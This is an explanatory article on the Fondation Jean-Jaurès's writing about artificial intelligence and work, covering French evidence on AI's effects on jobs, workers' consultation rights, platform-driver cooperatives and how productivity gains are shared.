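# The Fondation Jean-Jaurès on artificial intelligence, jobs and work

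## The foundation and its publications on AI and work

The Fondation Jean-Jaurès is a French centre-left think tank with close ties to the Socialist Party. It is named after Jean Jaurès, the socialist leader assassinated in 1914. Pierre Mauroy, François Mitterrand's first prime minister, created it in 1992. It publishes short policy texts, surveys and books, holds debates, and runs an archive on the history of socialism and the labour movement.

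Some of the foundation's authors now write about artificial intelligence (AI), particularly large language models, programs that learn from huge quantities of text and can draft, summarise or translate on request. For a left-wing think tank, this is largely a subject about work: which jobs change, who decides how an employer uses the software, and who receives the money it saves. The foundation's writing on these questions is scattered across separate texts, on different subjects and under different headings, so it matters who wrote each one and in what capacity.

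### Close to a party, legally separate from it

Henri Nallet, who succeeded Mauroy as president, recalls in *Une vie socialiste*, a book of interviews with Mauroy, that his predecessor modelled the foundation on those of the German parties. Each large German party has a foundation that is legally separate from it but belongs to the same political family. The Friedrich Ebert Foundation, close to the Social Democrats, is the obvious counterpart.

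French law first defined a foundation in an act of 23 July 1987, which says that people or organisations create one by irrevocably committing assets to a non-profit work of general interest. Lescure's (2009) training slides for the French Greens list three forms available to founders from 1987: a company foundation with a limited life, a fund under the umbrella of the Fondation de France, or a foundation "recognised as of public utility". In a self-description reproduced by the directory Motherbase (*Fondation Jean-Jaurès*), the Fondation Jean-Jaurès says it has held public-utility status since its creation and calls itself the first of the French political foundations.

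In *Intervention de Pierre Mauroy*, a speech from the years when François Hollande led the Socialist Party, Mauroy said that the foundation's legal status required it to be independent, but that it worked in "profonde harmonie" (deep harmony) with the party and belonged to the socialist family. On Think Tanks, an international directory, lists "no affiliation" in its entry *Fondation Jean Jaures*. That is defensible given the statutes, but rather misleading about the people involved. Mauroy himself led the Socialist Party from 1988 to 1992 and presided over the foundation from 1992 until his death in 2013, according to a biographical text from Astrid, an Italian research foundation.

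On Think Tanks lists Mauroy, Nallet, Laurent Azoulai and Michel Debout as the founders. Gilles Finchelstein has since been one of the foundation's leaders.

The public record contains less information about the foundation's funding. The foundation asks for gifts and legacies on its website. In *Question écrite n° 39277*, a written question to the interior minister, National Assembly member Pierre Bernard asked how much the state had given the foundation in 1994 and 1995. He was following up a ministerial reply of April 1996, and he asked the same question about the Kurdish Institute of Paris. His question contains no figures, and figures from those years would be a poor guide to the foundation's present budget.

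### What it publishes, and in whose name

The foundation sorts its publications into surveys, essays and books, and notes, which are short signed policy texts. The note format is about as old as the foundation's public life. Mauroy's *Voyage au cœur de l'Internationale socialiste* (1996), the second of the "Notes de la Fondation Jean-Jaurès", was timed for the Socialist International's congress in New York that September. Mauroy was then president of both the foundation and the Socialist International, so his note was hardly separate from the institution that published it.

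The distance is greater in *L'IA est bel et bien entrée dans l'atelier des mondes académiques* ("AI has well and truly entered the workshop of the academic world"), a text on AI in universities by Étienne Cazin that the Fondation Jean-Jaurès published on 13 November 2026. Cazin directs the centre for Asia-Pacific, Africa and the Middle East in the international affairs department of Sciences Po, the Paris university of social sciences. The editors introduce the text as his analysis, given "for" one of the foundation's observatories, and a co-director of that observatory signs a separate preface. So the foundation chose the subject and the author and lent its name, but the introduction does not present the argument as a position of the foundation, still less of the Socialist Party.

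Surveys are a little different from notes based on argument, because several people sign them and much of their content rests on respondents' answers. Maëlys Bannier, Antoine Bristielle, Amandine Lebreton, Jérémie Peltier and Christophe Robert signed the Fondation Jean-Jaurès' *Baromètre du pouvoir de vivre 2026* (2026), which came out nine days before Cazin's text. It covers hardship beyond purchasing power, in food, housing, health, work and social support. A reader can accept the responses in a survey like this and still reject the five authors' interpretation of them, a separation that isn't possible with a note based on argument.

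The website's subject headings partly explain why these publications are scattered. The seven headings are democracy, economic and social affairs, environment, Europe, history, international affairs, and society. Neither technology nor work has a heading. The barometer appears under economic and social affairs, but Cazin's text, which is about how a profession does its job, appears under international affairs, so someone who browsed only the economic pages would miss it.

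### The observatory of technology and digital affairs

Besides its general output, the foundation runs observatories, each of which commissions and publishes texts on one field. The most relevant here is the Observatoire de la tech et du numérique (observatory of technology and digital affairs), which François Backman co-directs. It numbers its texts as "acts", like those of a play, and Cazin's is act XIV.

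Backman's preface to that act places it in the field of work more firmly than the website's heading does. Academics now write with AI and many do not admit it, he observes, and he calls this a classic case of "shadow AI", the use of AI tools at work without the employer's knowledge or approval. He adds that they behave in this like any employee of any company. He then widens the subject to the future of research, and to the freedom of researchers who depend on language models of mostly American and British origin. (The French word he uses is "anglo-saxons", which covers the English-speaking world in general.)

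Both concerns are typical of an observatory that studies technology, since labour is only one of the things technology affects. The fourteen instalments in the series are therefore not all about employment. Act XIV itself concerns work in a single profession, university research, which is unusual because researchers largely choose their own tools and work without close supervision. Claims handlers and warehouse pickers seldom do, so conclusions about academics' use of AI will not apply to them without further argument.

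### A dated inventory

Two further texts come by way of Miroir Social, a French website on labour relations where members post material for one another. Miroir Social's page *Fondation Jean Jaurès* collects the posts that bear the foundation's name. Jacky Lesueur posted both texts there. The dates below for those two are the dates of his posts, and the notes themselves may be older. In order of date, the texts that bear on AI or on work are these:

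- **27 January 2026.** *Pour une véritable « refondation sociale »* ("For a real social refoundation"), which Lesueur relayed. It links the weakening of employees' rights, trade unions and collective bargaining to the estrangement of working-class voters from the governing left. AI is not its announced subject, but it concerns the institutions through which employees would have to negotiate over AI.
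- **9 April 2026.** *La vraie course à l'intelligence artificielle est sociale, pas technologique* ("The real race for artificial intelligence is social, not technological"), again relayed by Lesueur. The announced questions are what AI may do to work, and what productivity gains could keep labour and capital in balance.
- **4 November 2026.** The *Baromètre du pouvoir de vivre 2026*, by Bannier, Bristielle, Lebreton, Peltier and Robert. Work is one of several sources of hardship it covers; AI is not its subject.
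- **13 November 2026.** *L'IA est bel et bien entrée dans l'atelier des mondes académiques*, by Cazin, a university administrator. He asks how academics can use AI ethically and scientifically, and what becomes of authorship when a model drafts the prose.

Only the texts of April and 13 November are about AI, and they barely overlap. One starts from how income is divided across the economy, the other from a researcher working at a keyboard. Two texts are thin evidence of a foundation doctrine on AI and employment, though the thirteen earlier acts of the observatory's series may well add to it. Miroir Social files the April text under employment and skills, labour relations, and economic life, which gives some indication of the readers Lesueur thought would find it useful.

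### Terms a reader needs

Much of the confusion in arguments about AI and jobs comes from the word *exposure*, which means the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could perform or assist. If a clerk's job consists of ten equally long tasks and a language model can do or help with four, the job is 40 percent exposed. This figure does not predict that four in ten clerks will lose their jobs, and it counts tasks the software would take over together with tasks the clerk would still do, only faster.

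DG Trésor, the economic directorate of the French finance ministry, explains that AI can affect employment in two opposing ways. Automation can reduce the demand for labour and eliminate jobs, which its economists call the displacement effect. But AI can also bring productivity gains, or more output per hour worked, which can lower costs and so stimulate demand. The same exposure to AI can therefore lead to fewer jobs, the same number or more, depending on demand. For example, an office might have fifty employees who each process eight files a day, for a total of 400. If AI lets each employee process ten, the office needs only forty people for the same 400 files. If lower costs raise demand to 500 files, it needs all fifty, and above 500 it has to hire.

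*Algorithmic management* is the use of software by an employer to assign, monitor, rate or sanction work, and it differs from both of these. Examples include a delivery platform that assigns orders to riders and cuts off those with low scores, and a warehouse that times each movement through a handheld scanner. The software directs the worker, whereas Cazin's academics use AI as a tool. A job can be heavily managed by algorithm even when AI performs hardly any of its tasks.

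French employees influence such choices mainly through *social dialogue*, meaning consultation and bargaining between employers and workers' representatives, sometimes including the state. It happens at the national, industry (*branche*) and company levels. AI is already a subject of company-level bargaining. In *Négocier l'intelligence artificielle*, Greenan, Napolitano and Pillosio (2024) mapped negotiations on it in French firms from 2017 to 2024. This period starts before the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, which they say revived the debate and widened the range of occupations that automation might reach.

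Employees in French companies are represented through two channels, which foreigners easily confuse. Trade union delegates normally negotiate agreements, which bind the employer once both sides sign. The *comité social et économique*, or CSE, is an elected staff body that the employer must consult on certain decisions. Companies with at least eleven employees must organise elections for one. In companies with at least fifty, the CSE has wider powers, and the employer must consult it before introducing new technology. The committee can call in an outside expert before giving its opinion. The employer must wait for the consultation to finish but can disregard the opinion, so the CSE can delay a project and make the employer disclose information, but it has no veto.

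The *labour share* is the part of the value produced that goes to workers as pay and social contributions. The contributions count because they finance pensions, health insurance and unemployment benefit, and in France they are a large part of the cost of an hour of work. For a single firm, the share equals the full hourly cost of labour divided by the value produced in an hour. If an hour of work yields €50 and costs €32.50, the labour share is 65 percent. If AI then raises the yield to €55 and the hourly cost stays the same, the share drops to about 59 percent. If the hourly cost rises to €34, employees are better off, but their share still falls to about 62 percent. The share returns to 65 percent only if the hourly cost rises by 10 percent, as productivity did, to €35.75.

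## What the notes say AI does to jobs and professional work

Étienne Cazin's note for the Fondation Jean-Jaurès is about how academics do their work, not how many academics there will be. French economists have spent much of 2026 studying how many jobs there will be across the whole labour market. Their evidence is a useful check on how far Cazin's argument can be generalised.

### Undeclared use, in universities and elsewhere

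Backman's comparison of academics who hide their use of AI to the employees of any company is fairly accurate. The National Assembly's social affairs committee heard three economists on 8 April 2026 (Assemblée nationale, *Effets structurels prévisibles de l'intelligence artificielle sur le marché de l'emploi*, 2026). Laure Baquero, who handles forecasting at Unédic, which manages French unemployment insurance, described the same pattern in firms. People first used generative AI in private, then brought it to work on their own initiative and without supervision. Simon Bunel, an economist at the Banque de France, said one reason is that a subscription to ChatGPT or Mistral costs about €20 a month, so an employee can bring a personal tool to work and produce more than a colleague.

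Backman also cites the growing number of articles in peer-reviewed journals as proof that academics have adopted AI. This evidence is weaker, because researchers were publishing more and more long before ChatGPT, since their careers depend on it. One would need to know how much the growth sped up after 2022.

Genre and Parpais cite a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 firms, which found that two-thirds of French firms with 20 or more employees were using generative AI at the start of 2026, mainly in support functions. The survey covers only use that managers know about and admit to, so the total is presumably higher. These firms have not necessarily become much more productive. Baquero told the committee that real gains require an organisation to deploy the tools throughout, and that this had hardly begun.

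### Goldstein's article

Cazin takes his main example from an opinion article by Antonin Broi and Thibaut Giraud in *Le Monde* of 29 August 2026. Simon Goldstein, an American philosopher, was among the first researchers to acknowledge openly that an AI had written an article he published. Goldstein says he supplied the initial idea, reread the text several times, made several hundred comments and took the main decisions about its composition. Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote most of the prose and developed part of the argument. Goldstein refers readers to a detailed report on the collaboration.

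Cazin writes in a heading that the model is neither an author nor an invisible servant, and the old categories do fit badly. A ghostwriter is a person who has agreed to go unnamed, whereas this text mixes one man's intentions with automatic calculation, editorial choices and the books of generations of dead writers. Goldstein has hardly any claim to authorship if it means composing the sentences. He has a good claim if it means deciding what a text argues and answering for it, though an incomplete one, since some of the argument came from Claude.

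Goldstein's way of working is one observed case, which isn't enough to support Cazin's prediction that such a scene will become the daily life of academics. Someone who volunteers the details of an experiment is not a typical user. Philosophy also consists almost entirely of prose, whereas a chemist or an archaeologist who handed over all the writing to AI would still have most of the job left.

The case does show which parts of professional work move to AI first. Goldstein kept the idea, the judgement and the responsibility, while Claude did the drafting, which senior people in many professions give to junior ones. Olivier Fayssat, a member of the National Assembly, made the same point about notaries, the lawyers who authenticate French property sales and wills. He told the hearing that there will always be notaries to take responsibility for the deeds, but that only one clerk in ten will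 remain, a ratio that is a guess. Still, established professionals can gain from AI while their assistants lose out, and Goldstein's experience is evidence only about the established professionals.

Not everyone who corrects AI drafts does so on Goldstein's terms. Danielle Simonnet, another member of the Assembly, said that translators now mostly correct texts that AI has translated, and that they suffer from it. In reply, Axelle Arquié, an economist at the research centre CEPII, used the sociologist Juan Sebastián Carbonell's term "augmented Taylorism" for jobs in which AI takes over the valuable part and the human only checks the result. She applied it to lawyers and consultants too. Bunel was less gloomy, saying that short-term studies find job satisfaction rises for some users, who are glad to be rid of thankless tasks, and falls for others.

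Ipsos questioned 12,000 people in September 2026 for the "pouvoir de vivre" barometer, which the Fondation Jean-Jaurès ran with a coalition called the Pacte du pouvoir de vivre. Among those who had worked for at least five years, 44 percent said their working conditions had worsened over the past five years and 11 percent said they had improved. That period began more than a year before ChatGPT was released and included a burst of inflation and the end of the pandemic, so the figures provide background but don't measure AI's effect on working conditions.

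### Dependence on English-language models

Backman's other worry was researchers' dependence on models from the English-speaking world. The economists at the Assemblée nationale discussed a similar dependence in the wider economy, but gave different impressions of how tightly France is bound to American suppliers. Arquié pointed out that under the American Cloud Act a US judge can order the seizure of data held in France if an American company runs the data centre, and she asked whether foreign suppliers could withdraw access altogether. Bunel had sounded less worried in his opening statement. He noted that competition between models remains lively, with rivals two or three months behind the best ones and many people switching between ChatGPT, Claude and the French Mistral. He thought chip manufacturing was a better target for regulators.

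A researcher can therefore change supplier quite easily. The worry remains, though, because switching from one American model to another may still mean using a tool trained mostly on English texts.

### When lower costs create jobs

AI can displace workers in an occupation, but it can also lower costs and so increase demand for their work. Which effect is larger depends largely on price elasticity, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent.

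If AI multiplies output per hour by *g* and firms cut their prices by the same factor, the quantity they sell grows by a factor of *g*^*e*, where *e* is the price elasticity of demand. The labour needed changes by a factor of *g*^(*e*−1), so employment rises if *e* is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. With a productivity gain of 25 percent, firms need about 12 percent more staff if *e* is 1.5 and about 11 percent fewer if it is 0.5.

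*Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment*, the French Treasury's June 2026 study (Chopard, Cotet and colleagues), reproduces estimates of this elasticity by occupation from an OpenAI report. It is above 1 for software developers and graphic designers, and close to zero for firefighters and chief executives. It is probably also low for Fayssat's notaries, since cheaper deeds would not lead people to buy more houses. Bunel conceded that the growth in market share that protects manufacturing jobs may not help a strictly domestic trade like theirs.

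All this assumes that prices fall. The French firms surveyed by Genre and Parpais expect larger productivity gains over the next three years, but no significant drop in their selling prices and a moderately negative effect on employment. In the example above, a 25 percent productivity gain means 20 percent less labour if prices and sales stay the same. Demand could still grow if quality improves, or if the owners and employees who receive the savings spend them elsewhere. But much of the optimistic case depends on lower prices raising demand, and that effect seems likely to be limited.

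Some French evidence is optimistic. Aghion, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand*, found that firms which adopted AI between 2017 and 2020 later increased both sales and employment. Even occupations that other researchers had classed as replaceable by AI expanded. This was before generative AI, however, and the Treasury's economists note that firms which adopt AI may grow at the expense of competitors which don't.

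### Why exposure does not give a number of lost jobs

Estimates of the share of jobs exposed to AI range from 5 to 60 percent, according to Chopard and colleagues. Baquero, who reviewed the studies for Unédic, told the committee that the estimates vary because researchers in 2023 and 2024 credited generative AI with very different abilities and used different classifications of occupations. Some also made assumptions about what the public or future laws would allow.

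The Treasury's study cites work by Arquié and two co-authors that puts 3.8 percent of the task content of French employment at risk of automation now, and 16.3 percent in two to five years. These are shares of work, weighted by the size of each occupation, so even perfect estimates would not predict layoffs. A loss of 3.8 percent of tasks could mean that everyone has about an hour a week free for something else, or that a few occupations disappear.

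The press has nevertheless turned such figures into job losses. The committee's chairman, Frédéric Valletoux, complained that newspapers had reported 5 million jobs destroyed when the study by Arquié's observatory gave a percentage of tasks and left out any effect on demand. (France has roughly 30 million jobs, and 16.3 percent of 30 million is 4.9 million, which is presumably how the number arose.)

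Whether AI replaces workers or helps them also matters. Chopard and colleagues reproduce a ranking of French occupations in which telemarketers are both highly exposed to AI and easy to replace. Legal experts, architects and doctors are also exposed, but much of their work is unlikely to be automated, so AI is more likely to complement them.

The same caution applies to a French estimate of who is most exposed to AI. *Les femmes occupent 63 % des postes les plus exposés à l'IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports a ranking by economists at the business school HEC Paris and the Banque de France, in which accounting, administrative and secretarial staff come first. About 4.5 million employees are in the most exposed group. Nearly 63 percent of them, or some 2.8 million, are women, compared with 49.5 percent of all employees. Most of these women have jobs very different from Cazin's or Goldstein's. The ranking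 helps policymakers see where problems may arise, but gives little indication of how serious they will be.

### Fewer young people hired

*Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, which the Banque de France published on 8 October 2026, provides the best French evidence of AI's actual effect on jobs so far. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* (2026), the researchers combined administrative records of hires and departures from January 2019 to March 2026 with a survey of firms' use of AI. To measure each occupation's exposure to AI, they had a language model rate how well AI could do the tasks listed in the public employment service's directory of occupations, allowing for expertise, physical presence and human contact. They then compared the most exposed occupations with the least exposed.

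Between November 2022 and March 2026, permanent-contract hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28.3 percent in the most exposed occupations and by 7.5 percent in the least exposed. The 20.8-point difference is the part of the decline that might be related to AI. This difference narrows with age, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026).

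In the exposed occupations this comes to about 75,000 fewer hires a year. Rahmoune (2026), in *Alerte sur l'emploi des jeunes*, used a headline claiming that AI destroys 75,000 permanent contracts a year, which is wrong because departures fell too, by 23 percent in the most exposed occupations and 6 percent in the least. A highly exposed occupation that used to have 1,000 young people arriving and 1,000 leaving each year would now have about 720 arriving and 770 leaving, a net loss of 50. If departures had not fallen, the loss would be 280. Bergeaud and colleagues also found no significant difference in total employment between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

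This is still bad news for graduates looking for a first job, who gain nothing when existing employees keep theirs. It is less certain that AI is the cause. Chopard and colleagues point out that a weak economy affects young people's employment more than older people's, and Bunel warned the Assembly that after-effects of the pandemic coincided with the arrival of generative AI.

Two other results make the AI explanation more plausible but don't settle it. Insee (2026), the national statistics institute, observes that employment has turned down over two years in computer programming and other highly exposed activities, in France and the United States, while the value these activities produce is rising. A slump alone would normally lower both. The job cuts also appear to fall mainly on young entrants. These cuts are hard to reconcile with the estimate that demand for software is elastic enough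 to protect developers' jobs.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used American payroll records covering millions of workers up to June 2026. They found no widespread job displacement, but employment of people aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of less exposed people their age. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The Treasury's study had cited their earlier figure of 16 percent, for July 2025.

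### How quickly the evidence is ageing

Nearly all of this concerns models that newer ones have surpassed. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of them. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its model Claude Fable 5.2.

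That weakens several of the more reassuring claims. The Treasury's study cites productivity gains of 14 percent for customer service agents and 26 percent for software developers, but it already suggested that these figures were too low. The estimate that AI can automate only 3.8 percent of French work today is now hard to believe as a measure of what the technology can do. In April, Arquié could still describe agentic AI, which carries out a series of tasks by itself, as a technology that companies had not deployed. Her work with co-authors suggests that with wide adoption, over 30 percent of the tasks in more than 40 percent of occupations would become potentially automatable.

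Cazin's prediction, by contrast, looks stronger than his single example suggested. Even the process he describes, in which a philosopher makes several hundred comments on a draft, may soon seem labour-intensive.

The index doesn't estimate how many jobs will be lost to this exposure, though. A freelance project has a written brief and a defined end, unlike much salaried work. An agent that succeeds on 41 percent of projects fails on the rest, so a client still needs someone competent to check which ones succeeded. At present, that person has usually learned the trade by doing junior work.

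## Who decides how AI is used, and who receives the gains

An employer who adopts AI can hire fewer juniors, shorten the working week, raise pay or keep the savings. The choice depends largely on who has the power to make it. This point connects the two notes that Jacky Lesueur relayed on Miroir Social in early 2026.

### Two notes from early 2026

The April note calls the race for AI social rather than technological, and asks which productivity gains could keep labour and capital in balance. Gains won't do this unless someone bargains for a matching rise in pay or legislates for it. Lesueur's summary on Miroir Social names no author or policy measure, so it isn't evidence that the foundation wants, for example, a shorter working week or a tax on AI.

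According to the January note, whose summary doesn't mention AI, the weakening of unions and employees' rights is partly responsible for working-class disaffection with the governing left and with democracy. This is a strong causal claim, and a sceptic could point to deindustrialisation or immigration instead. But if it is even partly right, the April question becomes harder, because the unions that would have to negotiate over AI are losing strength.

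The foundation has since returned to the defence of unions. *Trump, Orban, Meloni* (2026), its report with the Friedrich Ebert Foundation on far-right attacks on trade unions, ends with an offer from both foundations to keep working with unions and public officials on union rights.

### What employees' representatives can already do

French employees have some say over AI, mostly over when companies introduce it, because those with at least 50 staff must first consult their works council (the CSE). The council normally has one month to give its opinion, or two if it calls in an expert.

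A court in Nanterre, near Paris, enforced this right in an interim order of 14 February 2025, suspending a company's AI project until the consultation ended. The employer had begun a pilot of several AI tools before the CSE had given its opinion, and argued that a pilot was only an experiment. The judge ruled that the company had begun to implement the tools, because employees were already using them. This matters because firms usually introduce AI through pilots. However, the order only gave the CSE more time, since it has no veto.

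The European Union's AI Act classes as high-risk the AI systems that employers use to recruit, promote or dismiss people, monitor their performance, or allocate tasks according to their behaviour or personal traits. Employers must inform employees and their representatives before using such a system. The act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these rules, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest, so a union that wants to rely on them will need to check the amended timetable. Since February 2025, the act has banned employers from using AI to infer employees' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.

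Neither consultation nor the AI Act gives employees a share of the gains; for that they need a binding agreement. Greenan and colleagues mapped company negotiations on AI starting in 2017, presumably because that is when France began to publish company agreements in a public database. But an agreement that mentions AI may promise only training or a discussion, so a count of such agreements would be weak evidence of who gets the money.

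Unions have also tried to make their negotiators better at negotiating over technology. In the DIAL-IA project, the research institute IRES, which works for the French unions, brought together the CFDT, the CFE-CGC, and the managers' and professionals' branches of the CGT and FO. They held workshops and in 2025 published a manifesto for social dialogue on technology, with practical tools for negotiators. The project produced guidance but didn't test whether firms that follow it treat their staff better.

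Other unions ask for similar things. UNSA's *Intelligence artificielle et emploi* (2026) calls for training, social dialogue and the protection of employees' rights. Training helps employees whose tasks change, but on its own it doesn't affect how the employer divides the savings.

### When the manager is an app

All these rights depend on having an employer. Most ride-hailing (VTC) drivers in France are self-employed, so they have no CSE at Uber, even though software manages them more closely than it does most office workers.

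On 4 March 2020, the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for private law, ruled that a former Uber driver's independence was fictitious and that he was an employee. The court noted that Uber's algorithm set the fare, and that Uber could reduce it if the driver had taken an inefficient route. The app offered him rides without always giving the destination, and could log him off temporarily after three refusals. He could lose access to his account altogether if he cancelled too often or if passengers reported problems.

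IRES (2026), in a study of Uber drivers, disputes this kind of description. It finds that drivers go along with the app's notifications, and sees in this neither disguised subordination nor allegiance. It calls reclassifying them as employees a dead end. Consent isn't a very convincing answer to the court, though, since ordinary employees also consent to their managers' instructions.

Uber drivers find it hard to contest how the company organises their work without the data it holds on them. In 2022 and 2023, 120 drivers in Paris used their right of access under European data protection law to obtain their records from Uber. They learned some of what the algorithm did, but they had no power to change it.

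### The cooperative proposal

The foundation's most detailed plan for algorithmic management is in *Pour travailler à l'âge du numérique, défendons la coopérative !* (Giusti and Thévenoud, 2020), which proposes that platform workers join cooperatives that would employ them and bargain with the platforms. Jérôme Giusti is a lawyer who co-directed the foundation's justice observatory. Thomas Thévenoud, a former minister, wrote the 2014 law on taxis and private-hire vehicles (VTCs). They call the plan "celle de la Fondation Jean-Jaurès" (that of the Fondation Jean-Jaurès), so the proposal, unlike Cazin's note, can fairly be attributed to the foundation. It came out of conferences and a seminar that the foundation had held since June 2018 with drivers, platforms, unions and academics.

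They were responding to a government plan that they thought far too weak. The mobility law of December 2019 let each platform write its own social charter, covering matters such as decent pay, notice of changes and the grounds for ending a driver's contract. In return, the law would have stopped judges from using an officially approved charter as evidence that the drivers were employees. The main unions rejected this, and the CFDT wanted a minimum fare and real collective agreements instead. Socialist members of parliament took the law to the Constitutional Council, which struck down the restriction on judges on 20 December 2019 but let the charters stand.

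Giusti and Thévenoud use an existing legal form, the *coopérative d'activités et d'emploi* (business and employment cooperative, or CAE). A driver who joins becomes an "associated salaried entrepreneur", a status that took effect in 2016. The driver still chooses the hours and the car. The cooperative collects the fares, pays the driver a wage out of them and handles the accounts. The driver also gets an employee's social protection, including unemployment insurance, and a share of the cooperative's profits.

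The cooperative would then negotiate with Uber or its rivals on behalf of all its drivers. The negotiations would include the commission, a minimum fare, and the platform's duty to inform drivers of changes to the algorithm, or even to consult them. Giusti and Thévenoud suggest a standard contract for this, modelled on the one for taxi drivers. A large cooperative could also match passengers with drivers itself, as many French taxi cooperatives do. It could take over training for new and experienced drivers too, which is the report's only proposal on training.

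Drivers may gain less from such cooperatives than a comparison of fees suggests. Giusti and Thévenoud note that platforms take a commission of up to 25 percent, whereas cooperative members contribute 10 percent on average. But a driver who still gets rides through Uber would pay both. Suppose a passenger pays €100 and Uber keeps €25. If the cooperative takes 10 percent of the remaining €75, the driver keeps €67.50, before social contributions and the cost of the car. Uber would have to lower its commission to about 17 percent for the driver to keep €75. Some of the contribution pays for things the driver already buys, such as accountancy, and the cooperative may get cars and insurance more cheaply. Giusti and Thévenoud concede that they cannot model the net gain, because it depends on which services the drivers pool.

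So the plan depends on bargaining power, and therefore on how many drivers join. A Socialist bill in the Senate would have made membership compulsory for every platform worker. Giusti and Thévenoud thought this legally difficult and preferred voluntary membership, with public money to help cooperatives grow. Voluntary membership better respects drivers who want to stay independent, but a platform can send its rides to drivers who haven't joined. Most drivers' organisations showed little interest in the idea, and the platforms saw it as a threat to their business model.

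The cooperative would also be a legal "screen" between driver and platform. Giusti and Thévenoud present this to the platforms as an advantage because it removes the risk that a court will reclassify drivers as the platforms' employees. Drivers would gain an employer in the cooperative but lose the chance to be recognised as employees of Uber. The union FO wanted employee status for platform workers who sought it, and for those workers this would be a poor exchange.

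The report offers little on sanctions. A driver whom Uber cuts off would still belong to the cooperative but would bring in no fares to pay for a wage.

### What France did instead

Jean-Yves Frouin, a former senior judge, took a similar idea further in a report to the government on 1 December 2020. In the text on Vie publique, the government's public information site, Frouin proposes making employment through a third party the normal way to work with mobility platforms, rather than something the state merely encourages. The third party could be a cooperative or an umbrella company, which employs freelancers and invoices their clients. The Left (2021), a study for the radical-left group in the European Parliament, counted this among efforts to legalise what platforms were already doing unlawfully.

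The government chose sector-wide bargaining instead. In April 2021 it created Arpe, a public authority that organises talks between platforms and elected representatives of their self-employed workers. According to a hearing of the Assemblée nationale's inquiry into Uber's lobbying, the talks produced agreements on minimum pay per ride for drivers and delivery riders, and on how a platform may end its relationship with a rider. The CFDT had asked for something close to this in 2019, and also wanted workers to remain free to seek reclassification as employees. Giusti also gave evidence to the inquiry, and the Assemblée nationale's *Commission d'enquête relative aux révélations des Uber files* lists him as a lawyer for platform workers and co-director of the foundation's observatory.

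Drivers' cooperatives exist in France, but they haven't become the norm, and their reputation is mixed. *Transport public particulier de personnes à l'ère des plateformes et du VTC* (2026), published by Institut Sapiens, another French think tank, discusses them in a chapter on fraud and unfair competition.

The sponsors of a bill on platform work at the Assemblée nationale count more than 300 court decisions across Europe on the status of platform workers, and report that most courts reclassified them as employees. They also point out that the average case before a French labour tribunal took over 17 months in 2021, a long wait for workers who have lost access to the app they work through.

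The EU's 2024 directive on platform work deals with both problems. It requires member states to presume that a worker is an employee when the facts indicate control by the platform, unless the platform proves otherwise. It also requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close an account, an issue that Giusti and Thévenoud left largely open. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

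### Dividing a 5 percent gain

An invented example illustrates what the April note's question about labour and capital means for ordinary employees. A firm has 100 employees on a 35-hour week. Each hour of work produces €50 of value and costs the firm €32.50, so the labour share is 65 percent. AI then makes everyone 5 percent more productive. The firm can produce the same output with about 95 people, or with all 100 working about 33 hours and 20 minutes a week. Or it can keep everyone on 35 hours and sell 5 percent more, if customers will buy the extra output at the same price.

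| What the firm does | Value produced per week (€ thousand) | Labour cost (€ thousand) | Left for capital (€ thousand) | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 175.00 | 113.75 | 61.25 | 65% |
| Same output, about 95 people | 175.00 | 108.33 | 66.67 | 62% |
| Same output, week of 33 h 20 min, same weekly pay | 175.00 | 113.75 | 61.25 | 65% |
| 5% more output, same pay | 183.75 | 113.75 | 70.00 | 62% |
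| 5% more output, hourly pay up 5% | 183.75 | 119.44 | 64.31 | 65% |

A shorter week on the same weekly pay is already a 5 percent rise in hourly pay, which is the most employees can gain without increasing their share. Raising weekly pay as well would leave the owners with less than before. The table also suggests why an employer would rather concede a pay rise than shorter hours. Both keep the labour share at 65 percent, but the owners get about €3,000 more a week with the pay rise and nothing extra with the shorter week. If the firm can't sell the extra output, however, the pay rise has to come out of the owners' existing income, and the shorter week is the cheaper way to avoid cutting jobs.

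Profit-sharing can produce the same split as the pay rise. If the firm sells 5 percent more and keeps wages unchanged, it has an extra €8,750 a week, and a bonus of 65 percent of that brings employees' total to the same €119,440. The bonus disappears if the gain does, which suits employers better than employees. French law also exempts these bonuses from some social contributions, so they contribute less to pensions and health insurance than wages would. Giusti and Thévenoud count the exemptions as an advantage for drivers' cooperatives, but across a whole economy they would cost the welfare system money.

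That cost is one reason to consider taxes. The Assemblée nationale's hearing on AI and employment opened with a warning that AI will deeply affect a social model financed largely by work. In the illustration, a firm that goes from 100 people to 95 pays about 5 percent less in social contributions, while its owners' income rises by almost 9 percent. A higher tax on profits would recover some of the lost revenue. A tax on AI itself would be harder to design, because the tax office would have to decide which software counts as AI.

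Giusti and Thévenoud's plan would raise drivers' incomes through a lower commission and a share of the cooperative's surplus. It does not propose taxing platforms or shortening hours, since drivers choose their own.

### Competitiveness and measurement

Employers can object that a firm that shares its gains will lose customers to one that doesn't. In the illustration, a rival that kept hourly pay unchanged would spend about €3 less on labour for every €100 of output, and could cut its prices by 3 percent without reducing its owners' profits. This is a serious problem for an exporter with thin margins. It matters less where all the competitors are local and covered by the same agreement, which is a good argument for bargaining by industry rather than by company.

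At present, though, competition doesn't seem to be forcing French firms to pass their gains on to customers. Firms surveyed by the Banque de France expect higher productivity but no significant fall in their prices. If they are right, the gains will stay inside the firms and can be negotiated over.

In *Robots, IA, numérique*, Laroche (2026) questions the assumption that unions slow innovation and raises the possibility that social dialogue speeds it up. This is plausible for generative AI in particular, because many employees already use it without telling their employer. They have little reason to reveal how much time they save if the result is a smaller team, but a credible promise to share the gain would give them one.

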